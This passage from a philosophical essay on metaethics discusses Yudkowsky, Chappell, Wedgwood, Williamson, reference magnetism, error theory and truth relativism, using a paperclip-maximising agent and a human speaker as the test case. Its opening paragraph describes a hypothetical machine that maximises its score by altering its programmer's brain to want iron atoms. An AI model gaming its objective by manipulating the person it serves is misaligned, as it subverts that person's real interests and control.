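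He also describes a machine whose only goal is to give its programmer what he wants. It gets 20 points for supplying 20 units of something he wants weakly, and 60 points for supplying 30 units of something he wants strongly. If what he wants is scarce, the machine scores higher by altering his brain so that he strongly wants iron atoms, then supplying plenty of iron. None of us would call this a good result, although the programmer would get exactly what he wanted.

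Ord then asked what is fixed. He imagined Mary, who values only her own pleasure but would value everyone's if she heard certain arguments, and asked whether her "should" is about her own pleasure or everyone's. Yudkowsky replied that her starting point includes both her present concern and her responsiveness to those arguments. The ordinary word "should" takes that responsiveness into account, so it is about everyone's pleasure. Learning a new fact can therefore bring Mary closer to what she already meant by "should", whereas a drug that changed her values would only replace one standard with another.

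Yudkowsky acknowledges that people are not very consistent, and that hearing the same arguments in a different order might lead the same person to different final values. If so, her present state of mind doesn't determine a single function, and her "right" would have a definite meaning only where the different orders lead to the same verdict.

Several philosophers suggested the label "rigid designation" to Yudkowsky, and it seems to fit all this well, but he had reservations about it in 2012. He imagined three people who find a pie in the woods. One thinks a third each is fair, another wants the whole pie, and the third wants to give equal weight to everyone's idea of fairness. Yudkowsky says that a third each is fair, and that he isn't relying on any special power of the word. Someone who hears "numbers" and thinks of geometry has attached the sound to a different subject, so he hasn't made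 a false claim about numbers. Yudkowsky cares about equal division, whatever anyone calls it, and he thinks that talk of designation puts an unnecessary step between him and equal division. He also doubts that "designation" explains much unless someone explains it in terms of physics and logic.

But Kripke's notion doesn't require words to have any special power. Convention could have attached "Everest" to another mountain, and the name is rigid only because we keep using it for the same mountain when we describe other possible situations. Yudkowsky's verdict about the pill follows only if we use "right" in the same way. His reservations seem to be about whether the label "rigid" is important, not about whether "right" is used this way.

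He also argues in his 2012 post that rightness must be a matter of logic and not physics, because no change in the physical world, such as rewriting a stone tablet, could make it good to slaughter babies. Kripke's account of water weakens this argument. On that account, no change in the world could make water anything other than H2O, yet water is physical. Similarly, if "good" rigidly designates a natural property, as on Boyd's theory, rewriting the tablet won't change which property that is.

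### Two words instead of one

The counterfactual test doesn't distinguish the fixed-reference view from the better versions of contextualism. Under either view, Ann can say that converting people would be wrong even if everyone loved paperclips. Ann's and Clippy's statements have had the same truth values under both views in every case so far.

Contextualism and the fixed-reference view differ over what Ann and Clippy know when they know the meaning of "should". For a contextualist, "should" works like "I", whose reference depends on the speaker, and both of them have mastered the same rule. On the fixed-reference view, it is more like "bank", which is two words with the same spelling. English speakers have one "should" and paperclip enthusiasts have another. On this view, facts about what humans care about explain how Ann's word got its meaning, just as the presence of H2O in lakes explains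 how "water" got its. But a speaker can understand the words without knowing these facts, and they aren't part of any rule of the language.

Suppose Ann takes the drug and then says, "One should convert humans into paperclips." A contextualist will say she is speaking the same language as before, in a new context. The philosopher Richard Chappell, a critic of Yudkowsky, considers a version of himself with a killer's basic desires who says "Murder is right!" On Chappell's reading of the theory, this man says something true, but in a slightly different language from the real Chappell's. On Boyd's version, Ann is probably just saying something false in English, at least at first, because she learned the word "should" from a community whose usage human goods still regulate.

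The view also lets Ann say that Clippy shouldn't convert people, which Harman thought she couldn't properly do. On this view, whether Clippy should convert people doesn't depend on which demands it accepts. Yudkowsky himself has said that Clippy should give up paperclips, though he sees no point in telling it so, since a moral argument would not motivate it.

### Bob, Sally and abortion

Ann and Clippy may be different enough for us to accept that they are talking about different subjects, but this is harder to accept about two humans. Chappell raised the problem in the comments on Yudkowsky's 2008 post. Bob says "Abortion is wrong" and Sally says "No, it isn't." They are plainly disagreeing. But if Bob's word "wrong" stands for Bob's standard, and his standard forbids abortion, then what he said is true and Sally has no grounds for denying it. If she replies that abortion is right, and means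 that her own standard permits it, she has changed the subject. Chappell concluded that Yudkowsky was not analysing morality.

Yudkowsky replied that two people can disagree only if they are talking about a common subject and at least one of them can be wrong about it. He argued first that Bob can be wrong about what his own standard forbids, although Chappell had supposed that there was no disputing this. Bob's standard isn't a list in which he can look up abortion. Yudkowsky compared it to a Turing machine, an idealised computer that follows a fixed table of simple instructions. A machine with only six internal states and two symbols can print about 4.6 × 10^1439 ones before it stops. Someone could have the complete table and still have no idea what the machine will do.

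Bob could be wrong about his own morality in several ways. He may have the facts wrong, for instance by believing that a fetus is aware of the outside world. He may be confused about consciousness, and if he understood it better, he would draw the boundary of personhood elsewhere and even his general principles would change. His Christian upbringing may still decide the outcome when he weighs the arguments, without his noticing, even though he no longer regards it as a good reason for anything. Or he may believe that God's word settles every moral question and that the Bible prohibits abortion. If he is wrong about God's word, he has probably adopted many other moral beliefs for the same bad reason.

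This shows that Sally could correct Bob about his own standard. But people who argue about abortion don't think they are helping each other with self-knowledge, and Yudkowsky agrees that describing them that way would be unrealistic. To show what they are doing instead, he writes a conversation in which Bob and Sally are unusually clear about what they mean. Bob thinks most humans ought to be persuadable that abortion is wrong. Sally thinks most humans would come to agree with her if they knew the facts she knows and heard the arguments she has heard. So each claims to speak for a standard they share.

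Sally points out that they might be mistaken about sharing a standard, since neither can fully inspect their own. Bob answers that their standards don't have to be identical, only similar in the respects that matter for abortion. We can make his point more exact by treating their standards as functions, R(Bob) and R(Sally). If both functions give the same verdict on abortion, then Bob or Sally is wrong about that verdict, and they really disagree even if the functions differ on other questions. If the functions give different verdicts on abortion, Bob and Sally may both be right, each about a different subject, and wrong only in thinking that they disagree.

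So two people can be unable to tell whether they disagree. Bob and Sally could be certain only by working out what each would think after hearing every relevant argument, which nobody can do. This is an odd result, because we normally recognise a disagreement about abortion as soon as we hear one. Yudkowsky answers that they should presume they are talking about the same subject until they have strong evidence that they aren't.

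He has two reasons for this presumption. The first is that humans have very similar brains and tend to be moved by similar considerations. When three humans find a pie, all of them will think of dividing it equally, even if one would rather have the whole thing. The second is that people who reach similar answers to most moral questions have probably been asking similar questions. Similarly, two strangers who drive off separately usually end up in different cities, so if they keep arriving in the same one, they were probably both heading there.

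A dispute over what is fair can therefore have several sources. One person may have reasoned badly from a shared standard, or may have the facts wrong, for instance by thinking that there are two pies. Or the two people may attach different standards to the word "fair", in which case they want different things and have no common question to settle. Yudkowsky sees Clippy this way, and he also says that a paperclip maximiser and a pencil maximiser act differently but don't disagree about anything.

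Yudkowsky is reluctant to say that any human has a different moral standard from ours. He suggests that even a psychopath shares our standard if, once fully informed, the psychopath would choose to take a pill that cured him. Some psychopaths might refuse the pill, and then the presumption that they share our standard would fail. But Yudkowsky warns against concluding that people have a different standard merely because we dislike their arguments.

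It is a question for psychology how often people with different values are talking about different things when they make moral claims. Yudkowsky has said there is a human morality in about the same sense as there is a human height. Adults' heights vary within fairly narrow limits, so we can say roughly how tall a human is. One reader suggested a more pessimistic comparison, with human language. All human languages share some features, but a Finn and a Korean who know only their own languages can't talk to each other. If moralities are more like languages, many human disputes about right and wrong have no common subject. Nobody has settled which comparison is better, so it would be unwise to rely heavily on either.

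### Can anyone disagree with the speaker?

Another reader asked Yudkowsky whether he had made himself impossible to disagree with. If "should" stands for his standard, anyone who sincerely uses the word for something else is talking past him, and nobody can tell him that he is wrong. Another worry was that the move is too easy, since English speakers could use it to say that what Spaniards call *ética* isn't really ethics.

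Part of the answer is that Yudkowsky presumes other humans who argue with him are asking the same question he is, so they can show him that he has answered it wrongly. He can be wrong about the facts and about which arguments ought to move him. He also can't settle a dispute by reporting what he thinks, because his moral words don't refer to his opinions. Similarly, the Pebblesorters' great leader sincerely believed that a heap of 91 pebbles was correct, but was wrong because 91 isn't prime.

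But although he can be wrong about what his basic values are, he can't discover that those values, correctly understood, are the wrong ones. Chappell finds this implausible because he thinks we can sensibly wonder whether our deepest values are right, even if we imagine that we have finished reflecting on them. According to G. E. Moore's related open question argument, whatever natural property we propose as the meaning of "good", it seems possible to agree that an action has the property and still ask whether the action is good.

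Yudkowsky thinks he can explain why the question seems open. A full description of what "right" stands for would be enormous, and we wouldn't recognise it as the standard we use, so we could read it and still wonder whether an action that fitted it was really right. But if we could replace both "right" and the description with what they stand for, we would be asking whether a thing is identical with itself. In the same way, someone who doesn't know that 1,957 is 19 × 103 can wonder whether a heap of 1,957 pebbles and 19 heaps of 103 contain the same number, but that doesn't show that the numbers are different.

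This is a good reply to anyone who infers from the open question that goodness can't be a natural property. It is less convincing as a reply to Chappell, because he says that even agents who knew all the logical consequences of their standards could sensibly ask whether those were the right standards. Yudkowsky has to say that these agents would be confused.

### Is this relativism?

Many readers thought that Yudkowsky was a relativist who refused to call himself one. In the discussion of *Strong moral realism, meta-ethics and pseudo-questions*, a commenter called komponisto argued that his theory picks out one standard because humans happen to have it. If other creatures ask why we should do what we prefer instead of what they prefer, the honest answer is that we prefer it. According to komponisto, the general public already calls this "relativism".

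Yudkowsky denied that this was his answer. Asked why we should save babies, he says that children should live and be happy, without adding that humans like it when they do. He thinks that our finding this reason compelling is a fact about human brains, but not part of the reason. If it were, he would have to accept that eating babies would be right if we wanted to eat them. He rejects that view, which he attributes to relativists.

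The reply didn't satisfy komponisto, who had never thought that Yudkowsky would call baby-eating right if humans came to like it. He was asking why the word "right" should refer to this standard rather than any other, and the only explanation seems to be that the people choosing the word have human brains. He compared this to a mathematician who has to put two symbols next to two symbols to write down a proof that 2 + 2 = 4, though the proof doesn't appeal to that fact. Similarly, people can use their own brains to find out what "right" stands for even if no moral argument mentions brains. Komponisto concluded that human nature has a place in the theory of morality, though not in moral reasoning, and that this is enough to make the theory relativist.

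The two sides agree about nearly everything except wording. Yudkowsky is a relativist if that means thinking that no moral standard has authority over every possible reasoner, but not if it means thinking that an act becomes right when people's values change. He called his own theory "real and objective, just not universal". Harman believes that there are many moral frameworks and that nothing makes one of them absolutely correct. Yudkowsky could describe the same world by saying that there is one morality and many other things that various creatures care about instead. One commenter remarked that he says "morality" where other relativists would say "the morality that humans in fact have". This difference in wording affects what Ann and Clippy have said, but it gives Ann no argument that would persuade Clippy.

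### Chappell's remaining objection

Bob and Sally can disagree because each may be wrong about a standard they share. That explanation doesn't apply to Ann and Clippy, whose idealised values differ. Yudkowsky accepts that these two don't disagree. Chappell thinks he is wrong, because it is part of our idea of morality that two people could understand each other perfectly, have nothing left to learn, and still disagree about what is right.

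Some readers answered that such cases only seem possible because real people never fully know their own values. When Bob and Jane are both stubborn about abortion, we can't rule out that further reflection would bring them together, so they look like people with a deep disagreement about a common subject. Chappell replied that this disagreement is still shallow, like a dispute between two people who want the same result but differ about how to get it. A more complicated standard gives them more room for such mistakes but doesn't add any other kind of disagreement.

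Yudkowsky also objected to Chappell's method. In his view, a theory should explain the impression that people disagree, but we can't treat that impression as beyond question before we know what disagreement is. He is right that such impressions can mislead. The visitor and the local in Putnam's story would sound as if they disagreed about water, but they wouldn't be disagreeing. However, that impression goes away once both speakers learn about H2O and XYZ, and it isn't obvious that Ann's would go away once she learned about clippyflurph.

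Chappell's own view doesn't require Clippy to be open to persuasion. One of his critics imagined an agent that wants to write the first thousand Fibonacci numbers on the Moon, leaving out the 137th. If we tell this agent that the omission is arbitrary, it will ignore us, because listening wouldn't help it write the numbers. Chappell agrees that it might never change its mind. He also allows that some intelligent agents may have no concept of what they ought to do. But he thinks an agent with radically different values could have the same concept as we do, and could try to live up to a standard outside itself. If such an agent said that it should leave out the 137th number, it would mean the same thing by "should" as we do, and it could be wrong.

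## One proposition shared by every speaker

If Chappell is right that an agent with radically different values can mean what we mean by "should", Clippy can be wrong about right and wrong much as someone can be wrong about the distance to the Moon. On this shared-proposition view, whenever Clippy uses a genuine moral "should", its sentence expresses the same proposition as Ann's. If both sincerely utter the test sentence, they agree. If Ann utters it and Clippy replies "It is not the case that one shouldn't convert humans", exactly one of them is right. If Clippy makes the stronger claim that one should convert humans, they can't both be right, but both are wrong if conversion is optional.

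The view leaves open who is mistaken. Nearly everyone who holds it would say Clippy is, but that is a moral judgment and they need moral arguments for it.

This view explains why Ann keeps telling Clippy that one shouldn't convert humans even after she has learned all about its standard. She was never talking about that standard. But the view does not yet explain why Clippy's "should" would refer to the same thing as Ann's and not to paperclip production, given that Clippy corrects its use of the word against the paperclip count and will never do otherwise.

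### Moral words as ordinary words

Williamson (2021) argues in *Moral Anti-Exceptionalism* that we should treat moral language like any other language, and so apply the same general theory of meaning to it, until someone gives us a good reason not to.

His evidence is partly grammatical. "Four good nurses helped" combines a mathematical word, an evaluative word and a descriptive one. "And", "or" and "if" can join any two declarative sentences, whatever they are about. We work out a sentence's meaning from the meanings of its parts, so those meanings must fit together. Linguists also use the same framework for "must" in "You must apologise" and in "It must be raining".

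The best-developed theories of this kind use truth-conditions. They treat the content of a sentence much as Kaplan did, and they pair each predicate with a function from possible worlds to the things it applies to there. Williamson takes such a function to model a property, so there is a property that acts have in exactly the worlds where they are wrong. We might be able to describe this property in non-moral words. If torturing children for fun is necessarily wrong, then on his view "wrongly torturing children for fun" and "torturing children for fun" describe the same property.

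So Ann's sentence and Clippy's each express a proposition, but not necessarily the same one. "Water" is an ordinary word too, and the inhabitants of Putnam's two planets use it for different liquids. Williamson allows that two communities could use "good" for different properties, each of merely local interest. In his example, a predator judges that catching its prey would be good, the prey judges that it would be bad, and both are right because they don't disagree. He adds that many metaethicists think central moral words are not local in this way, because words that play the same regulating role in the lives of different creatures refer to the same property.

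His starting point raises a difficulty for those metaethicists. For most words, what a community refers to depends on what its members deal with and how they use the word. If "should" keeps its reference when its use changes as much as it does between Ann and Clippy, it is unlike "water", and someone has to explain the difference without a special theory for moral words.

### Reference from practical role

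Ann and Clippy both use "should" to decide what to do. Ralph Wedgwood proposed in *Conceptual role semantics for moral terms* (2001) that a moral term's role in practical reasoning determines both its meaning and the property or relation it stands for.

Logical words show how this could work. Someone who understands "and" infers "A and B" from A together with B, and each of them from "A and B". These inferences are guaranteed to lead from truths to truths if and only if "A and B" is true when both parts are true and false otherwise. The rules of inference therefore fix what "and" means regardless of the speaker's beliefs, so a geographer and a flat-earther mean the same thing by it.

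The rule for "should" leads from a judgment to a plan: if you judge that you should do something, intend to do it. Plans aren't true or false, so we can't ask which interpretation of "should" makes the rule preserve truth. But we can ask which one makes the resulting plans correct. Applied to the worked case, the argument runs:

1. Ann and Clippy both move from "I should do this" to the intention to do it.
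2. "Should" refers to the property that an action must have for this move to lead to a correct intention.
3. Which intentions are correct does not depend on what the agent values.
4. So Ann's word and Clippy's refer to the same property.

If it is incorrect for anyone to intend to convert humans, then "One should convert humans" is false when Clippy says it, even if Clippy has counted carefully.

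The argument could fail at the third step. Suppose an intention is correct when it serves the agent's own idealised values. Then the correct plan leads to outcome A for Ann and outcome C for Clippy, and the rule no longer gives them a common verdict to be right or wrong about. To get a common verdict, we have to assume that some plans are correct for every agent, which is close to what someone who doubts that Clippy is mistaken will deny.

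Naturalists, who think moral facts are natural facts, find this assumption especially hard to justify. The blog post *moral twin earth* (2011) considers two ways they might describe an ideal agent. If being ideal only requires following a good procedure, such as making one's beliefs and principles coherent, agents with different starting points can end up with different moral views. If it also requires valuing the right things, naturalists have to say which things those are, and the natural facts don't seem to favour one coherent moral view over the others.

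Schroeter and Schroeter (2003), in *A slim semantics for thin moral terms?*, object to the second step. They argue that Wedgwood can't show that a word refers to a genuine property by appealing to its power to guide action. On one reading of what he requires of competent speakers, we aren't entitled to assign the word any normative property. For example, a starter's "Go!" makes the runners run without referring to a property of running.

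Matti Eklund has examined at length, without endorsing it, the idea that a moral word's practical role determines what it refers to. In *Expressivism and Alternative Normative Concepts* (2026), he points out that prominent theories of moral reference also rely on other things, such as causal connections in Boyd's theory and widely shared moral beliefs in Frank Jackson's. He adds that it can seem mysterious how facts about guiding or motivating people could determine a word's reference.

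He also considers communities whose normative words have no straightforward counterparts among ours. Ann's "should" helps her decide what to do, but it is also connected with guilt, blame and apology. Clippy may have none of these. If so, their words share only part of their role, so the principle that words with the same role have the same reference doesn't apply.

Some realists think that speakers share a subject and also that reality itself favours some ways of acting. Eklund calls them ardent realists and suggests that they need practical role to fix reference. McPherson (2018), in *Ardent Realism without Referential Normativity*, replies that this thesis about reference does nothing to secure their view. Suppose, to take an invented case, that practical role did fix the reference of every "should" used in deciding what to do, and that the property it picked out was producing the most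 staples. Ann and Clippy would then contradict each other about a common subject, but it would be hard to see why either should care about it.

Another way to reach a stable reference starts from radical interpretation, the task of working out what someone means using only her behaviour and circumstances. In *Normative Reference Magnets*, Williams (2018) combines a "substantive" version of this with assumptions about what is actually right and wrong. On this version, the best interpretation is roughly the one that makes the speaker as reasonable as possible, which includes responding to things in a way that makes sense. If she blames people for doing what she calls "wrong", she is most reasonable if the word refers to acts that really merit blame. If the best interpretation were instead the one that made most of a speaker's beliefs true, Clippy's "should" would be about paperclips.

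This works well for humans with mistaken moral theories, but its implications for Clippy are less clear. If we interpret Clippy's "should" as meaning the same as ours, we have to say that Clippy is terribly mistaken in nearly every decision it makes. If we interpret it as being about paperclips, Clippy's beliefs are accurate but its aim is terrible, so neither interpretation makes Clippy very reasonable.

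### Reference from the property itself

The theory of reference magnetism, which goes back to David Lewis, starts from a problem that arises for all words. People have often called pyrite "gold". Their word could refer to gold, or to anything that is either gold or convincing pyrite, and the second interpretation fits their usage better because it makes what they said about pyrite true. Lewis answered that some properties are easier to refer to than others because they mark real divisions in the world. Being gold is such a property, unlike being either gold or convincing pyrite. On this view, a word refers to the property that has the best combination of fit with usage and ease of reference.

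Mark van Roojen, and later Billy Dunaway and Tristram McPherson, applied the idea of reference magnetism to moral words. If moral rightness is a reference magnet, two communities could follow different moral theories for centuries and still both be talking about rightness.

Some made-up figures show how much this requires in Clippy's case. Let a property's score be the share of a speaker's uses that it would make correct, plus a bonus for marking a real division. Suppose that rightness has a bonus of 0.3 and its rivals have none. A community of utilitarians might use "should" in a way that fits producing the most happiness 95 per cent of the time and rightness 80 per cent. Rightness then scores 1.10 and producing the most happiness scores 0.95, so the utilitarians are talking about rightness and are wrong in one case out of five. But Clippy's usage fits paperclip production 98 per cent of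 the time and rightness perhaps 5 per cent, so paperclip production scores 0.98 and rightness only 0.35. For Clippy to be talking about rightness, the bonus would have to be more than 0.93, which is nearly enough to make a word with no moral use, such as "umbrella", refer to rightness.

Defenders can reply that usage includes a word's practical role as well as what speakers apply it to. They need something like this anyway, because Clippy presumably has a descriptive phrase, "yields the most paperclips", that it applies to exactly the same actions as "should". The theory had better not make both expressions refer to the magnetic property, and the obvious difference between them is that only "should" settles Clippy's decisions. Reference magnetism therefore seems to need help from practical role, though only to narrow the list of candidates, which is a smaller role than Wedgwood gives it.

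Defenders of this view also have to explain why rightness is a magnet. The best examples of Lewis's favoured properties come from physics, such as mass and charge. Human goods like friendship and art look miscellaneous by comparison, while the number of paperclips is at least a simple property. Defenders can reply that biology and economics have their own distinct kinds, which physicists don't need, and that ethics may have some too. But they then need a reason to give this status to the kinds that matter in human ethics and not to those that would matter to a community of scholars who valued paperclips.

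### A concept that nobody can analyse

Non-naturalist realists think moral facts exist but are not natural facts, and many think our basic moral concepts have no analysis. Moore held that "good" stands for a simple property, which, like yellow, we cannot define. Derek Parfit and T. M. Scanlon instead treated the concept of a reason, in the sense of something that counts in favour of an action or attitude, as the basic concept that has no analysis.

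On this approach, Clippy doesn't need to apply "should" to the same things as Ann. If it has the basic concept, it can think about the property the concept stands for and have false beliefs about it. Ann and Clippy can both understand "should" even though Clippy thinks one should convert humans, just as two people can both understand "prime number" even though one thinks 91 is prime.

The comparison with primes also raises a problem. We can show the person who thinks 91 is prime its factors, and he will see that they count against his belief, but we have no definition of "should" from which to derive a result that Clippy must accept. Most non-naturalists also think that moral properties have no causal effects, so on their view Clippy can't have acquired the concept through contact with the property, as people did with water. Saying that Clippy simply grasped the concept doesn't explain how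 it did so. The best evidence that Clippy has the concept seems to be that its "should" settles its decisions, so we are again relying on the word's practical role.

*What Makes Normative Concepts Normative* defends several versions of the view that concepts are normative because they refer to normative properties. Eklund prefers the view that concepts are normative because of their role. If the first view is right, we can't infer that Clippy's "should" refers to a normative property from the premise that it is a normative word, because we would need to know what it refers to before we could tell whether it is normative.

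The claim that such concepts have no analysis is also open to dispute. In *Authoritatively Normative Concepts*, McPherson offers an analysis of one of them, the practical "ought", which settles what to do in a way that the rules of etiquette do not. He imagines an afternoon on which you can either have a pleasant conversation or count blades of grass. The choice has no moral significance, but you arguably ought to choose the conversation.

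This example matters for Clippy because the practical "ought" and the moral "ought" may be different concepts. When Clippy uses "should" to decide what to do, it seems to be using the practical one, while Ann's test sentence is a moral claim. Someone who shows that all agents that make decisions share the practical "ought" still has to show that Clippy has the moral one.

### If nothing has the required authority

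The error theorists J. L. Mackie and Richard Joyce agree that moral speakers make claims about a common subject, but they think these claims presuppose a kind of authority that nothing has. On their view, Ann and Clippy express the same proposition with the test sentence, and it isn't true.

As Finlay explains in *The error in the error theory* (2008), Mackie accepted that judgments about whether something meets a standard can be true, including judgments about whether an act meets or violates a moral standard. But he thought that people who call an act wrong also mean that there is a reason against it that doesn't depend on what anyone wants.

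The rules of chess and etiquette also apply to people who don't care about them. A guest who licks his plate has broken a rule of etiquette even if he dislikes etiquette. Joyce calls demands like these "weak" categorical imperatives. Moral demands are supposed to be "strong" ones, which nobody can disregard without being irrational. So Ann is claiming that Clippy has a reason not to convert humans, even though converting them serves everything it wants. Mackie and Joyce think there are no such reasons.

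Part of Joyce's evidence is how we judge people who don't share our standards. We don't stop condemning Caligula when we hear that he had no moral commitments. Finlay replies that we may be judging Caligula by our own standards, which matter a great deal to us. We can call an apple bad without thinking that its badness gives the apple a reason to do anything.

Joyce also answers the comparison with motion that Harman relied on. He argues that people believed in absolute motion because they hadn't thought much about relative motion, but they have always known that values might be relative and have overwhelmingly denied that moral values are. Finlay doubts that the denial is so overwhelming, since many undergraduates are drawn to relativism. He also argues that a universal assumption about a subject need not be part of what our words mean. For centuries almost everyone thought that water was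 an element, but their remarks about water weren't all false. Joyce thinks that morality is different because a system of values without this authority wouldn't be a moral system. He and Finlay therefore disagree about whether speakers who stopped believing in the authority would give up the word "wrong" or keep using it.

Error theorists may seem to side with Clippy. If "Converting humans is wrong" is false, as they claim, then its negation, "Converting humans is not wrong", should be true. And if whatever isn't wrong is permissible, then converting humans is permissible.

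Williamson uses this to argue against Jonas Olson, a recent defender of error theory. Suppose that "Torturing for fun is always impermissible" is not true, because no moral claim is. Then it is true that torturing for fun is not always impermissible, which is equivalent to saying that it is sometimes permissible. But this is a moral claim too, so by Olson's theory it can't be true. Olson could avoid the contradiction by saying that moral words have no meaning that can be negated. They would then be like "fghkl", since "He is not fghkl" isn't true of anyone. But error theorists usually want "wrong" to be like "haunted", which is meaningful but applies to nothing, so "not haunted" is true of every house.

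Some error theorists can reply that only claims about authoritative demands are false. "Permissible" would then mean that no such demand forbids the act. Someone who calls conversion permissible wouldn't be committed to moral authority, just as someone who says a house isn't haunted isn't committed to the existence of ghosts. Olson can't reply this way, because he thinks that permissibility also involves the special normative relation he rejects.

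Or they can say that a moral claim and its negation share a false presupposition. "Clippy has stopped making staples" and "Clippy hasn't stopped making staples" both presuppose that Clippy used to make them, and some philosophers think that if it never did, neither sentence is true or false. Williamson answers that we would need linguistic evidence for such a presupposition in moral language. He also thinks that the presupposition wouldn't change the truth-conditions. Even if "haunted" and "not haunted" carried the same false presupposition, "not haunted" would still be true of every house.

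| Sentence | If only claims about demands are false | If a shared presupposition removes truth-values |
|---|---|---|
| One shouldn't convert humans. | false | neither |
| One should convert humans. | false | neither |
| It is not the case that one shouldn't convert humans. | true | neither |
| It is not the case that one should convert humans. | true | neither |

If the only false claims are those about demands, the verdicts are the same as in the staple agent's ranking, where the three outcomes tied. Clippy would be correct to deny Ann's sentence, but Ann would also be correct to deny that one should convert humans, and neither would be recommending anything by doing so.

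### Knowing what is right without caring

Suppose instead that the test sentence is true. Clippy would keep its values even after learning every relevant fact, and it seems to be a relevant fact that one shouldn't convert humans. So a fully informed Clippy would apparently know this. It would sincerely say the test sentence, believe what Ann believes, and go on converting people. It is unclear whether Clippy could do all this and still understand what it was saying.

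Some philosophers say that it could, because a speaker can understand a moral claim without caring about it. Clippy might classify difficult cases correctly, see what follows from a moral principle, and find mistakes in Ann's reasoning. It would treat the wrongness of conversion as most of us treat a fact about the geology of Mars. McPherson and Plunkett (2024) describe a position that would fit this reply, on which moral facts might not be authoritative in themselves, even if they help to determine what we ought to do in the authoritative sense. Clippy could then accept a moral fact and still ask whether to act on it.

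But this reply is hard to combine with the idea that practical role fixes reference. Clippy's moral "should" no longer settles what Clippy does, so the word's practical role can't be what makes it refer to the same thing as Ann's. Something else must do so, such as Clippy's willingness to defer to human usage, or reference magnetism. Clippy must also settle its choices in some other way. If it uses a second word for this, which might also sound like "should", the reply leaves open whether that word means what Ann's does, which was the hard case.

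Other philosophers say that an agent who is never moved by moral judgments doesn't have the concept. Hare thought that people sometimes use "good" in inverted commas, to mean roughly what others call good. If Clippy said the test sentence without being moved, it would be doing the same, like the visitor at the royal court, and wouldn't be agreeing with Ann. We might have similar doubts about someone who can predict exactly which jokes will make people laugh and calls those jokes funny, but has never found anything funny himself.

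On this reply, Clippy can share Ann's concept if it uses "should" to settle its choices. But then, when Clippy sincerely says that one should convert humans, it expresses a false belief that no amount of information or reflection would correct. So there is at least one fact that Clippy doesn't know, even though we described it as fully informed, and the shared-proposition theorist must explain why Clippy can't discover it.

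Wedgwood's approach allows an intermediate position, on which speakers are rationally committed to following the rule for "should" but sometimes fail to. A smoker who judges that she should stop and then lights another cigarette still understands "should". Clippy might similarly understand the test sentence and be irrational in ignoring it. However, the smoker usually follows her judgments and probably regrets the cigarette. Clippy would ignore its moral judgments without regret whenever they conflicted with making paperclips, so it is hard to see what would show that it was committed to the rule at all.

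Kantians could reject the example because they think moral requirements are requirements of reason, so an agent that reflected fully and without error would come to care about them. If they are right, Clippy could not exist as described. They would then have to identify a mistake in Clippy's reasoning that someone could recognise without already caring about people.

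## One proposition whose truth depends on who assesses it

On the shared-proposition view, Clippy is missing a moral fact that no amount of information would reveal to it. Truth relativists agree that Ann and Clippy express the same proposition with the test sentence, but hold that it is true by Ann's standard and false by Clippy's, so Clippy need not be missing anything.

Suikkanen credits two philosophers with bringing this kind of relativism into metaethics. Max Kölbel's *Faultless disagreement* uses it to explain how two people could disagree about whether Picasso was a better artist than Matisse without either being at fault. John MacFarlane's *Assessment Sensitivity* (2014) works out the rules in more detail, mostly for "tasty". MacFarlane leaves open whether all evaluative words work like "tasty", but points out that if they do, moral words do too.

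Clippy can be wrong about what its own standard implies, for example when it hasn't heard that humans run the wire factories, so "true by Clippy's standard" doesn't just mean "believed by Clippy". The standard can also be idealised. The blog post *Relative Truth and Disagreement* (2007) describes a version in which "Abortion is wrong" is true for someone if her idealised self would conclude that abortion is wrong.

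### Pairs of worlds and standards

"Mars has two moons" is true in the actual world and false in a possible world where Mars has only one. Most philosophers accept that propositions are true or false relative to a world in this way, and they don't conclude from this that the number of moons is a matter of opinion. Moral relativists of this kind hold that a moral proposition is true or false only relative to both a world and a standard.

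The three-outcome model gives us two worlds to try this on. In w1 the paperclip figures are the original ones. In w2 humans run the wire factories, so outcome A comes first on both rankings. The test sentence then has these truth-values:

| World | By Ann's standard | By Clippy's standard |
|---|---|---|
| w1: original figures | true | false |
| w2: humans run the factories | true | true |

We can write its content as the set of pairs at which it is true:

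- {(w1, Ann), (w2, Ann), (w2, Clippy)}

This set is the same whoever is speaking, so Ann and Clippy express the same content. Contextualists use the speaker's standard earlier, to work out what the speaker has said. For them, Ann expresses the set of worlds {w1, w2} and Clippy expresses {w2}, which are different propositions.

Clippy's reply, "One should convert humans into paperclips", has the content {(w1, Clippy)}. It is incompatible with the test sentence because their contents have no pair in common. If we add the staple agent, the bare denial of the test sentence has the larger content {(w1, Clippy), (w1, staples), (w2, staples)}.

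Relativists can also explain why Ann thinks conversion would still be wrong if everyone came to love paperclips. When she considers that possibility, she assesses the proposition at a different world but still by her own standard.

Dreier points out that relativism and its rivals use almost the same mathematics. We can turn any set of pairs into a function that takes a standard and returns a set of worlds. When the standard is the speaker's, contextualists call this function the character of the moral sentence. Allan Gibbard, an expressivist, uses very similar pairs. The theories differ in how they use these objects. Relativists think Ann says and believes the whole set of pairs, while contextualists think she says and believes only the set of worlds her standard selects.

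### Whose standard to use

To decide whether a claim is accurate, we need to know which world and which standard to use. MacFarlane takes the world from the situation in which the speaker makes the claim, and the standard from the person assessing it, who can be the speaker, a listener or someone who reads the claim a century later. A claim is accurate, as assessed by a given person, if and only if its content is true relative to the speaker's world and that person's standard.

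Nonindexical contextualists accept the same contents but take the standard from the speaker. They are contextualists because the speaker's situation still settles whether a claim is accurate. They call the view "nonindexical" because moral words don't change their content from speaker to speaker, as "I" does. In w1, the two views give these verdicts on the test sentence:

| Speaker | Assessor | Truth relativism | Nonindexical contextualism |
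|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | Ann | accurate | accurate |
| Ann | Clippy | inaccurate | accurate |
| Clippy | Ann | accurate | inaccurate |
| Clippy | Clippy | inaccurate | inaccurate |

So if Clippy miscounts and says "One shouldn't convert humans", a relativist will let Ann reply that Clippy has said something true by accident. A nonindexical contextualist will say that Clippy's claim was inaccurate whoever assesses it, because it was false by Clippy's own standard.

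We can't tell which theory is right from how people use the word "true". In ordinary speech we apply "true" to what someone said, and we call it true just when we would say it ourselves. Ann would not say that one should convert humans, so on both theories she will call Clippy's reply false. The nonindexical contextualist adds that Clippy's act of asserting it was still accurate. This may seem less contradictory when compared with a view some philosophers hold about tense, that "It is raining" expresses a single proposition that is true at some times and false at others. If Ann says it during a storm on Monday, what she said is no longer true on a dry Wednesday, but her assertion was accurate when she made it.

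### Taking it back

MacFarlane admits that the rules for making assertions don't separate the two theories either. Under a natural rule, you may assert something only if it is true as assessed from your own position when you say it. The speaker is then also the assessor, so both theories permit the same assertions, including Ann's assertion of the test sentence and Clippy's denial of it.

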